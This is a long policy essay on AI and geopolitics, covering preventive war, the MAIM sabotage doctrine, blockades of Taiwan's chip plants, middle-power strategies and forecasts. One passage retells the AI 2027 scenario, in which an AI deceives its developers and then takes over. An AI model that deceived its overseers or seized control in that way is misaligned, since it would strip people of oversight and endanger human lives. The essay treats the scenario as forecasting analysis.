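The result depends heavily on which state has more bargaining power later. The example assumes that the rising state keeps everything both sides save by avoiding a war. In Fearon's model, as Powell restates it, the declining state makes the later offers and keeps those savings. With the same numbers, the threshold rises from 0.12 to 0.48, so the declining state attacks only if its chance of winning is about to fall from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent. A shift in power is therefore much less dangerous if the declining state expects to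 keep some bargaining power.

If the cost of war, c, reaches 0.4, a war is worth no more to the declining state than holding the prize for one year. The rising state can offer that much, so the declining state stays at peace however weak it expects to become. The cost could easily be that high between two nuclear powers. If a nuclear war would cost 10 a year instead of 0.2, a 2 per cent risk of one would raise the average cost to about 0.4.

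### What uncertainty does

In the example, both sides know exactly how power will shift, but nobody knows how AI will shift it. Suppose there is a 26 per cent chance that a rival's AI will cut a state's chance of winning from 50 to 20 per cent, and otherwise nothing will change. With the other numbers as before, war is already slightly better for that state, even though the shift it fears will probably never happen.

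A state that can wait for better evidence and still attack in time has less reason to attack now. The danger is greatest when leaders believe the shift in power will come without warning.

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that power often shifts because a state chooses to invest in new weapons, according to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* in Political Violence at a Glance. If its rival can see the investment and would attack to stop it, the state may decide not to invest. War becomes more likely when the rival has to guess whether the state is investing. The United States, for example, invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

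### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI. It is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They think a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps even by overcoming their nuclear deterrents. In their view, no major power would trust a rival with that much strength, so each would sabotage a project that seemed close to achieving it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

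Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it disables a rival's AI project before the project succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

Sabotage could begin with small, secret interference in a rival's training run. If the rival carried on, the attacker could move to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres or power stations, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The main example of a trigger in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. The paper recommends that governments tell each other what would provoke sabotage, build data centres far from cities, and agree on ways to check each other's projects. If the threat of sabotage deters both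 sides, neither races for dominance and neither has to attack.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims and gives each a rough probability, assuming that the previous ones are true:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
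| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that events follow the MAIM prediction. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, a risk that anyone recommending the strategy has to accept. These are one analyst's guesses. Delaney also notes that the claims affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

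### Whether a rival could see the danger in time

Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what its chips are computing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and buildings are poor measures of progress because a better algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials in January 2025 even though they had been watching Chinese AI for years. A government could miss a breakthrough, or mistake a large commercial data centre for part of a bid for dominance and attack it. Spying to measure a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its methods, so each side would try to stop it.

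Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these problems come from the race itself, and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They expect governments that fear sabotage to accept more openness to avoid it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, calls this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025), because a state needs good information to make a credible threat, but under this plan it would get that information by making the threat.

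Better information might not bring peace. As in Powell's account of 1939, a government could learn that its rival really was about to dominate it. Openness helps most when fears are exaggerated or when it gives both sides time to agree on limits.

### Where to draw the line

AI takes over research gradually, with no event as clear as a nuclear test. MIRI notes that a developer could automate a little more each month without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. It also thinks that a rival that waited for fully automated research would act far too late, because the final step to a decisive advantage might be very short. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford also gives the lack of a clear line as one reason to doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence.

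Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack on its power grid must be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. They also expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years, which would leave time for small acts of sabotage to serve as warnings.

A vague warning probably works better against attacks on the power grid than against the automation of AI research, because everyone agrees that blacking out a country is hostile, while American companies openly aim to automate AI research and regard it as normal business. A Chinese warning against such automation would therefore have to change what Americans think is acceptable, and American officials might dismiss the warning as a bluff.

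### Whether sabotage would work

Developers keep copies of their models, so they can restart a damaged training run from an earlier point. MIRI doubts that malicious software could destroy enough chips, since different companies run different hardware in many places and can switch it off when they detect an attack. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI, which slowed progress on both sides but didn't stop it.

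Developers could also spread training over many sites or move it underground. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that this would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid heavy fortification for this reason. They also say that the largest data centres are hard to hide or bury because they give off so much heat, and that protecting them would take time and money away from research.

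*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raises a more basic problem. The threat of sabotage gives a determined state little reason to stop its AI project, because it loses the project whether it stops or a rival wrecks it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the rival can keep increasing the damage it does, and that slowing a project is useful even if it continues. However, increasing the damage eventually means attacking things other than AI, which makes a wider war more likely.

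### What China would have to lose

The case for attacking depends on how much harm an American lead would do to China. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to free its owner from the threat of nuclear retaliation. This is partly because the defender could add decoys, keep its command systems off computer networks, or smuggle warheads into the attacker's country. If Fearon is right, China doesn't need to start a war to survive an American lead.

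Fearon thinks that nuclear weapons make it nearly impossible to conquer a nuclear-armed state, but do much less to settle who controls disputed territory such as Taiwan. He accepts that the first army to use AI well might take or hold such territory. In the terms of the worked example, American AI might barely change China's chance of survival but greatly reduce its chance of winning a war over Taiwan. A Chinese leader who cared enough about the island could see that as a reason to fight sooner. This motive could weaken if China expected its own forces to improve faster than AI improved American forces. Fearon guesses that AI would favour defenders, because an attacker has to cross open ground or water while exposed to better sensors and weapons.

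Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than its actual capabilities. Karl Mueller, the RAND analyst who wrote another chapter of the collection, points out that Beijing may not want to stop American AI. It could let American companies take the risks, copy the results and try to use them better. Chinese developers have so far stayed within months of the leaders this way. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. That scepticism makes an early attack less likely, but could also cause a sudden panic if they turned out to be wrong.

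In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three ways that fear of a rival's AI lead might cause a war and judged the probability low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) than to stop a rival from getting one. On current trends the United States is more likely to have such a monopoly, so the greater danger might be an American attack on Chinese data centres or chip plants. The United States already tries to slow Chinese AI with export controls, which cost far less than a war.

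Other RAND researchers look for ways to make an attack less tempting. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose "AGI Rideout", which would make the American AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks and prepare the armed forces to counter a rival's new weapons. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors restraint and reassurance over threats of sabotage. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI both to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a replacement without that rule. This would address the commitment problem directly, but Beijing would need a way to verify it, and Washington might not want to accept that constraint.

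### Stopping Taiwan's plants to slow the United States

Mueller lists chip foundries among the possible targets of a preventive attack, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. MIRI suggests drawing red lines around advanced chipmaking or large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can monitor more easily than research. If Beijing tried to slow a rival by attacking its chip supply, Taiwan's foundries would be the likely target.

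China could probably stop Taiwan's chip plants with a full blockade or missiles, but this would not remove the chips already in American data centres. After a one-year halt in production outside China, the United States would still have five or six times as much compute as China.

A halt would slow American AI, however. On the growth rates used earlier, a developer's effective compute grows about sevenfold a year, of which new chips provide 2.5-fold and better methods 2.8-fold. With no new chips, only the better methods remain:

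time needed during a halt = time needed without one × (log 7 ÷ log 2.8)

The ratio is about 1.9, so any given advance would take nearly twice as long:

| Time to the feared advance without a halt | Time with a halt | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 12 months | 23 months | 11 months |
| 24 months | 45 months | 21 months |

The table assumes the halt lasts the whole time, which would be hard to achieve with a blockade. It also shows that Beijing would gain the longest delay by acting years ahead, when the threat was still speculative. By the time the danger was clear, American developers would already have most of the chips they needed.

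The real delay could be shorter. OpenAI used at most 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an emergency, a developer with that share could get a normal year's growth in compute by taking about another 22 per cent from cloud customers and other users. Those users would lose services, but the US government might accept that if it believed it was close to a decisive lead. But if researchers need ever more chips to find better methods, progress would slow more than the table suggests.

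Causing this delay would do China serious harm. Bloomberg Economics estimates that, as a share of output, a year-long blockade would cost China nearly three times as much as the United States. Chinese companies would probably lose access to smuggled chips and to much of the compute they rent abroad. Beijing would also risk war with the United States, and it would destroy or endanger the chip industry on an island it claims as its own. It could first try stealing model weights or sabotaging American data centres through cyberattacks, which would do China less harm and be easier to deny.

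A blockade makes more sense as a way to bargain. Unlike missiles, it leaves the plants standing, so Beijing could offer to let chip shipments resume if Washington agreed to slow its most advanced AI projects. But such a deal would have the same commitment problem. The United States could accept, receive its chips and then speed up, unless China had some way to check what American laboratories were doing. China could also resume the blockade whenever it wanted something else, so Washington would have reason to refuse the first demand.

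This leverage will shrink as TSMC and its competitors build plants outside Taiwan, especially once packaging plants open in Arizona. A government that saw Taiwan's plants as its best means of stopping American AI might therefore feel pressure to act before they lost their importance. But halting production would have little effect on chips already installed, so that pressure alone seems too weak to cause a war.

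A war over Taiwan that began for political reasons could more easily spread to AI. Mueller notes that either country might then attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions. Delaney thinks strikes on American data centres would seem less outlandish once the two countries were fighting. Chinese planners who had ruled out such strikes in peacetime might then approve them.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes suggest

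Governments have several times attacked a rival's nuclear programme before it could produce a weapon:

| Attack | Immediate result | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor | Iraq started a larger, secret weapons programme |
| Al-Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor before it began working | Syria is not known to have rebuilt it |
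| Natanz, Iran, about 2009–10 | The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges | Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed the main enrichment sites | The Pentagon estimated a delay of one to two years, and a wider war followed in 2026 |

Most of these attacks delayed the target country's programme without ending its interest in nuclear weapons. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the Osirak strike made Iraq's leaders more committed to getting a bomb. The strike on Syria was the clearest success, but Syria's programme depended on a single reactor and foreign help, and the country was soon in a civil war.

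The attackers also chose much weaker countries that had no nuclear weapons. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered a strike in 1969. Neither government attacked, although both feared what China might do with the bomb. An attack on American AI would be riskier than any attack in the table, because the United States could destroy the attacker's cities.

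An attack on AI data centres would differ in other ways from the attacks on nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran. A reactor has few uses, while AI data centres also serve banks, hospitals and ordinary customers, so an attacker would do far more unrelated damage and find it harder to justify. A developer can also restore a model from a copy, which is impossible with a wrecked centrifuge. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but they have no equivalent measure of how close an AI project is to giving its owner a decisive advantage. Finally, China depends on trade with Taiwan and the United States, whereas the attackers of Iraq, Syria and Iran did not depend on trade with their targets.

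A year's delay rarely changes which country is ahead in nuclear weapons, but it could in AI, which makes attacks on AI more tempting. In December 2026, the best public American and Chinese models were only about three to eight months apart. If Beijing believed that a short lead in AI could be decisive, it might value even a brief American delay, provided that its own developers could keep working during the repairs.

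## How other countries take sides, pool resources or hedge

Most countries, including the middle powers, cannot build frontier AI and have little hope of stopping anyone else from building it. Middle powers have economic or technical weight but cannot match the United States or China alone. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes three ways for them to keep access to the best models: ally with one of the two powers, play them against each other, or build a national system. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) adds a fourth, sharing the effort with other states.

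| Choice | Example | Main cost | What makes it credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align with one power | United Kingdom | The stronger partner can demand more later | The ally supplies something its partner keeps needing |
| Build a national system | France | Heavy spending on models that may stay second-rate | Enough chips, power and money to keep up for years |
| Pool with others | European Union | Slow decisions, and members may make separate deals | Binding joint purchases |
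| Buy from both sides | Malaysia | Either side may cut off supplies | A market that both sides want |

### What each choice costs

Siding with the United States creates a commitment problem. Once an ally's banks, hospitals and army rely on American models, Washington can ask for more in return, and it cannot make a binding promise not to. Winter-Levy and Leicht point to December 2025, when the United States reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain over British food standards. Export controls can also apply to models. A legal analysis listed by Just Security calls the breadth of a US order on Anthropic's models "unprecedented". Some governments want legal guarantees of access, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, but a contract with an American company does not bind the American government.

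An ally is safer if it supplies something in return. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht recommends "compute-for-access" deals, in which a country quickly builds data centres for American developers and gets access to their best models. This gives the country some leverage because the developers would lose compute if the deal collapsed. But the chips in the data centres come from American suppliers, so the United States could probably replace the data centres sooner than the country could replace the chips.

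Many governments want national AI systems because they fear that Washington will change the rules or use their dependence against them, as CNAS (2026) observes. France has supported Mistral and Canada has supported Cohere, but neither company's models match the best American or Chinese ones. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht dismisses anything short of a serious attempt to reach the frontier as "sovereignty theatre". This is too harsh if the aim is only to have a backup. A backup is worth paying for if:

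yearly chance of a cut-off × loss from a cut-off × share of the loss the backup prevents > yearly cost of the backup

Suppose a country with an output of $2 trillion faces a 2 per cent chance each year of a cut-off that would cost it 3 per cent of its output. A national model that prevented half the loss would be worth about $600 million a year. But if a free open-weight model could prevent 40 per cent of the loss, the national model would add only about $120 million a year. Both models need chips to run on, so a country that fears a cut-off may gain more from its own data centres than from training its own model. A country can keep chips and copies of open-weight models, though both gradually become outdated. It cannot keep models that run on foreign servers, and for these Winter-Levy and Leicht are right to warn that AI can't be stockpiled like oil.

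Pooling resources would help countries other than the United States and China less than their number suggests. At the end of 2025, those countries combined had only about twice as much AI compute as OpenAI used, and American companies owned many of the chips.

Middle powers could pool their bargaining power. The blogger guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, proposes that countries that control chokepoints negotiate together for access to American models. This would cost them much less than building rival models. He accepts that Washington might split the group by offering members separate deals. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* suggests binding agreements to buy from one another's companies, which would give those companies reliable customers. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the United States needs such a coalition too, because no Western market can match China's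 scale alone.

Countries can easily buy from both sides while markets stay open. Winter-Levy and Leicht expect this approach to fail if the world splits into blocs. They advise middle powers not to commit to any strategy that would cut off their access to imported frontier models.

### The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

These three countries have the strongest position because chip plants constantly need their products. Winter-Levy and Leicht contrast ASML's machines, which need regular servicing, with a country's training data, which may lose its value as leverage after one sale.

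All three countries also earn a lot from China, so they have reason to resist some American restrictions. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, earned roughly 40 per cent of its revenue there in the year to March 2025. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory plants in China with American equipment. South Korea is a treaty ally and supplies most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, but in 2025 the United States withdrew the two companies' open-ended permission to import more of this equipment, even for maintenance, and offered yearly approvals instead.

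In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it control over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen. China retaliated by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November. The government's AI strategy of July 2026 treats dependence on non-European AI providers as a security weakness, according to dWealth News' *Has AI Changed the Global Order?*.

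South Korea is using American hardware to become less dependent on American models. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and companies, partly for training Korean models. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) compares South Korea with Singapore and India and describes a mixture of hedging, selective alignment and mediation between the United States and China.

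### The Gulf states

The Gulf states have capital, cheap energy and governments that can approve projects quickly, and that speed may be the most valuable of the three. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. Each year of delay cost an American site about $550 million, while doubling its electricity price cost $441 million. A typical project took 22 months to start running in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany.

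The UAE sided most clearly with the United States. When Trump visited in May 2025, the two countries announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In return for Nvidia's chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. G42, which leads the project, had already begun removing Chinese equipment under American pressure.

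American officials have released the chips in stages. In November 2025 they approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42 and the same number for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Each approval covered at least 80,000 H100-equivalents, about the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. The full UAE campus could hold more than 4 million H100-equivalents, so the UAE will need many more approvals, which gives it a reason to keep its promises about China.

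The Iran war, which began in February 2026, showed another risk of aligning with the United States. Iran attacked Gulf states that host American forces, and in March it damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Tech Policy Press' *What middle powers risk when AI goes to war* describes these as the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase, as a possible target. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for treating investment in data centres as a "loyalty test" and then also using the centres for military work.

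By September, Emirati officials were planning to spread most of the campus across the country, according to Reuters' sources. They were also considering underground sites, air defences and mountain shelters for military data. Separate sites could still run models for many users, but training one large model across them would be harder. The sources expected the 1-gigawatt first phase to go ahead with extra protection, and G42 said work was progressing as planned.

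Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated what the war could do to the UAE's appeal:

| Scenario | Assumed effects | Value of a data centre in the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| No war | None | Highest of the ten countries |
| Short war | Six-month delay, 10% higher building costs, insurance at 0.5% of investment a year | 1.7% below the United States |
| Long war | One-year delay, 20% higher building costs, insurance at 1% of investment a year | 7.8% below the United States, sixth of ten |

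The building costs exclude chips and servers, and the researchers call the estimates highly uncertain. A one-year delay would cost an American site about 5.5 per cent of its value, so a developer facing that wait might still choose Abu Dhabi in the short-war scenario, but not in the long-war one. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* finds that American companies are exploring foreign sites and the UAE and Saudi Arabia are competing to host them. The war seems to have made Gulf compute more expensive without ending the partnership.

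### Southeast Asia and India

Malaysia has tried to host both sides. American companies run data centres there, and ByteDance is a major customer. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use Huawei's chips, and withdrew the statement a day later after it drew attention in Washington. That July, Malaysia began requiring permits to export or tranship American AI chips.

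The American licensing rule of November 2026 makes this balance harder to keep, because it favours American-owned data centres and may drive out Chinese tenants. Malaysia could therefore move closer to the American side without its government choosing to.

Singapore joined the US-led San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains in mid-November, but days later the rule named it as a place with a high risk of diversion. Singapore also uses Chinese models. In November 2025 its national AI programme released a version of its Southeast Asian language model based on Alibaba's Qwen, after building earlier versions on models from American companies.

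India also signed the declaration, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*, and has an AI partnership with Washington. Google, Microsoft and Amazon announced tens of billions of dollars of Indian investment in late 2025. But India also subsidises its own models and computing centres, and a summary in Just Security reports that changing American export rules have made India wary of relying on American technology. India's size helps it bargain because no American company wants to lose so many users, but slow construction weakens its position. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, building a year faster would move India from fifth place to second.

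### The European Union and Russia

The European Union plans to become independent in computing but still depends on American chips. In June 2025 it received 76 expressions of interest in its "AI gigafactories", large computing centres with public support. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that no construction had begun a year later. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, also received its first chips in June 2025. A year later, it had been running about 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for six months.

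Trade terms also tie Europe to the United States. In a joint statement of August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security standards in line with American ones. Companies rather than the EU would make most of the purchases, but no European company could supply a substitute. The following month ASML, Europe's strongest chip company, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, the continent's best-known AI developer.

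Russia has fewer choices because Western sanctions have barred it from buying advanced chips since 2022. US officials said in 2024 that about 90 per cent of its imported microelectronics came from China. Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, also used Alibaba's published model weights as the starting point for YandexGPT 5 Pro in 2025, which saved it a great deal of compute. China has no comparable need for Russian AI. Russia can offer energy, military cooperation and experience from the war in Ukraine in return, but China is too short of AI chips to spare many.

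### The American and Chinese offers

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate AI supply chains. Winter-Levy and Leicht describe it as an exchange of American technology for allied contributions to chipmaking. The American AI export programme offers foreign buyers packages of chips, data centres, models and software. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026.

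| | Participants | Terms | Results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration | United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, UAE, United Kingdom | Cooperation to protect sensitive technology, without immediate trade restrictions | Five planned working groups and a proposed $250 million fund |
| American AI export programme | 33 consortia led by 19 companies | Priority review of export applications | Commerce Department has chosen the sellers |
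| WAICO | 29 founding states, including China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan | Cooperation on AI development and governance | Founding agreement signed |

*UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the declaration's signatories, which do not include Taiwan or the Netherlands, the homes of TSMC and ASML. *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026) describes the working groups. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports the proposed fund and a $50 million project to check cargo in Panama, and questions how the United States will pay for them. The fund is less than half of what Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate a year's delay costs a single 100-megawatt data centre, so it could pay for customs checks or studies but not much infrastructure.

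By July, the export programme had received three times as many applications from sellers as officials expected, and officials warned that they were short of staff, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* and Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, describe the November selection. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The Atlantic Council reports that the programme also offers loans, help for partner countries' own AI companies, and a technology corps within the Peace Corps.

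Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. A long list of sellers therefore does not show that it is changing what other countries buy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), which Winter-Levy and Leicht helped to write, recommends concentrating on treaty allies and on undecided countries in the Global South. Companies left to themselves will favour rich customers such as the Gulf states, so public loans would matter most in poorer countries.

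China presents WAICO as a way to meet developing countries' needs. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the founding and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, or 1,000 a year for dozens of countries, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports. China's free models and its companies' cloud services, telecoms networks and power equipment have probably given it more influence than WAICO has so far. China's weakest point is chips, which it cannot promise to other countries in large numbers.

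### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, France brought governments and AI companies together behind a declaration on AI safety that neither the United States nor China signed. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) listed six governments. A day later, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) listed nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but no Chinese developer did.

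Signatories agreed to work on common tests for frontier models, publish non-sensitive results, and warn one another about serious incidents. Developers promised to be able to shut down models they control. They also promised to support independent testing, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the declaration sets no deadlines or penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks means of enforcement.

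The Paris Call lets middle powers deal directly with American companies when the American government does not take part. Britain's AI Security Institute gives the group expertise in testing. But the signatories could not stop Washington from restricting exports of American models, and they have no agreement with the Chinese developers whose open-weight models their citizens can download. France's diplomacy has been uneven. In September, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human control of the most advanced AI, but France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

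### Whether blocs are forming

In a true bloc, members would buy mainly from one side and refuse the other. Declarations cost little to sign, so purchases and enforceable promises are better evidence:

| Country | Declaration | Purchases and commitments |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | San Francisco | American chips and a promise to cut Chinese AI ties, but released a model based on Alibaba's Qwen in 2025 |
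| Singapore | San Francisco | American chips, and a national language model based partly on Qwen |
| South Korea | San Francisco | A large order of American chips, partly to train its own models |
| Indonesia | WAICO | American chips, some of which served a Chinese company |
| Russia | WAICO | Mainly Chinese electronics and some Chinese model weights |

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had acquired about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a Shanghai company to use. Indonesia could join China's organisation and still need Nvidia's chips, because China could not supply an equivalent.

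Most of the world outside China, including countries that side with Beijing in diplomacy, depends on American designers for advanced chips. This dependence comes from the lack of a good alternative, not from political alignment, and American export controls reinforce it. If Huawei had chips to spare, some buyers would probably switch to it or buy from both.

Buyers of models mix American and Chinese products much more freely. Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. The figure overstates China's share of the whole market, because OpenRouter's customers probably care more about price than most, and large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider. But it shows many developers will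 use a Chinese model when it is cheap and good enough. Some of those models also run on American-owned chips, so a single purchase can support both sides.

Government bans have so far been narrow. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025, but private companies there can still download its models. A ban that covered private companies, or a large foreign order for Huawei's AI chips, would be stronger evidence that countries are forming blocs than any declaration signed in 2026.

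## How the speed and spread of AI progress would change the outcome

A lead in chips is worth more if AI improves quickly and rivals struggle to copy it. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman describe possible futures based on three uncertainties: whether AI will run into limits, how easily a follower can catch up, and whether China really races. They advise governments to assign probabilities to each one instead of planning for a single future. They add that policy can change these probabilities, since export controls make catching up harder.

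Four paths cover much of the range, though a real future could mix them:

| Path | Who gains most | Taiwan's chip plants | Motive for preventive attack | Middle powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, held by a few American companies | The United States and those companies | Vital until enough plants open elsewhere | Strongest | Lean towards Washington |
| Fast progress that spreads quickly | Countries that can run many copies and use them well | Vital for running models | Weaker | Buy from both sides |
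| Slow progress, adoption decides | Countries that use AI most widely, perhaps China | Less important during the 2030s | Weak | Hedge and build backups |
| Progress limited by agreement | Both powers, especially the one behind | A place to count and inspect chips | Low unless the deal starts to fail | Bargain for a seat and for access |

### Fast progress held by a few American companies

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors describe this path in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. A fictional American company uses its models to speed up its own research. China pools its chips in one national project and steals the company's model weights, but cannot catch up. By late 2027 AI does nearly all the research, and staff find signs that it is deceiving them. The story has two endings. In one, the company carries on because it fears China, and the AI takes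 over and kills nearly everyone. In the other, the United States slows down and builds an AI it can control, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

Many readers thought the scenario underestimated China. The AI Futures Project, which produced it, replied that "in the end, it all comes down to compute". It estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 per cent. In the scenario, China's national project gathers 10 per cent of the world's compute, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 per cent. At the growth rates used earlier, having 1.5 to 2 times as much compute puts a developer about 2.5 to 4 months ahead, so the scenario's gap of three to six months is roughly consistent with its assumptions about chips. The measured gap in 2026 was similar, although there is no public sign that China has pooled its chips.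 Chinese developers may have compensated by using published methods and distillation.

The group's argument about talent is weaker. It supposes that China might have two to four times as many good researchers, then dismisses this because, in its model, even a 1,000-fold increase in research talent speeds up progress only 25-fold. But if progress rises with a fixed power of talent, those figures imply an exponent of about 0.47:

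1,000^0.47 ≈ 25, so 4^0.47 ≈ 1.9

Four times as many researchers would then almost double the speed of research. If compute has the remaining exponent of 0.53, a fivefold American lead in chips would multiply speed by about 2.4. Talent could therefore offset much of the chip lead if China really had four times as many researchers. The group doubts that it does, because American companies recruit worldwide.

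The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. It also lowered the estimated chance of a very sudden acceleration, because developers must spend time training new models before they benefit from better methods. In the scenario, AI surpasses the best programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At the slower pace, that would happen between about May and December 2027. A delay of a few months would hardly change the balance of power, but a delay of several years could, as the project accepts.

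A war over Taiwan could disrupt this scenario. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that the United States might keep its lead in compute during such a war, since it would stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. It argues that a blockade or the seizure of outlying islands would be more dangerous, because Beijing could then use chip supplies as leverage. In this scenario, American companies need new chips from Taiwan every quarter, and the critical years would arrive before factories in Arizona could replace much of that supply.

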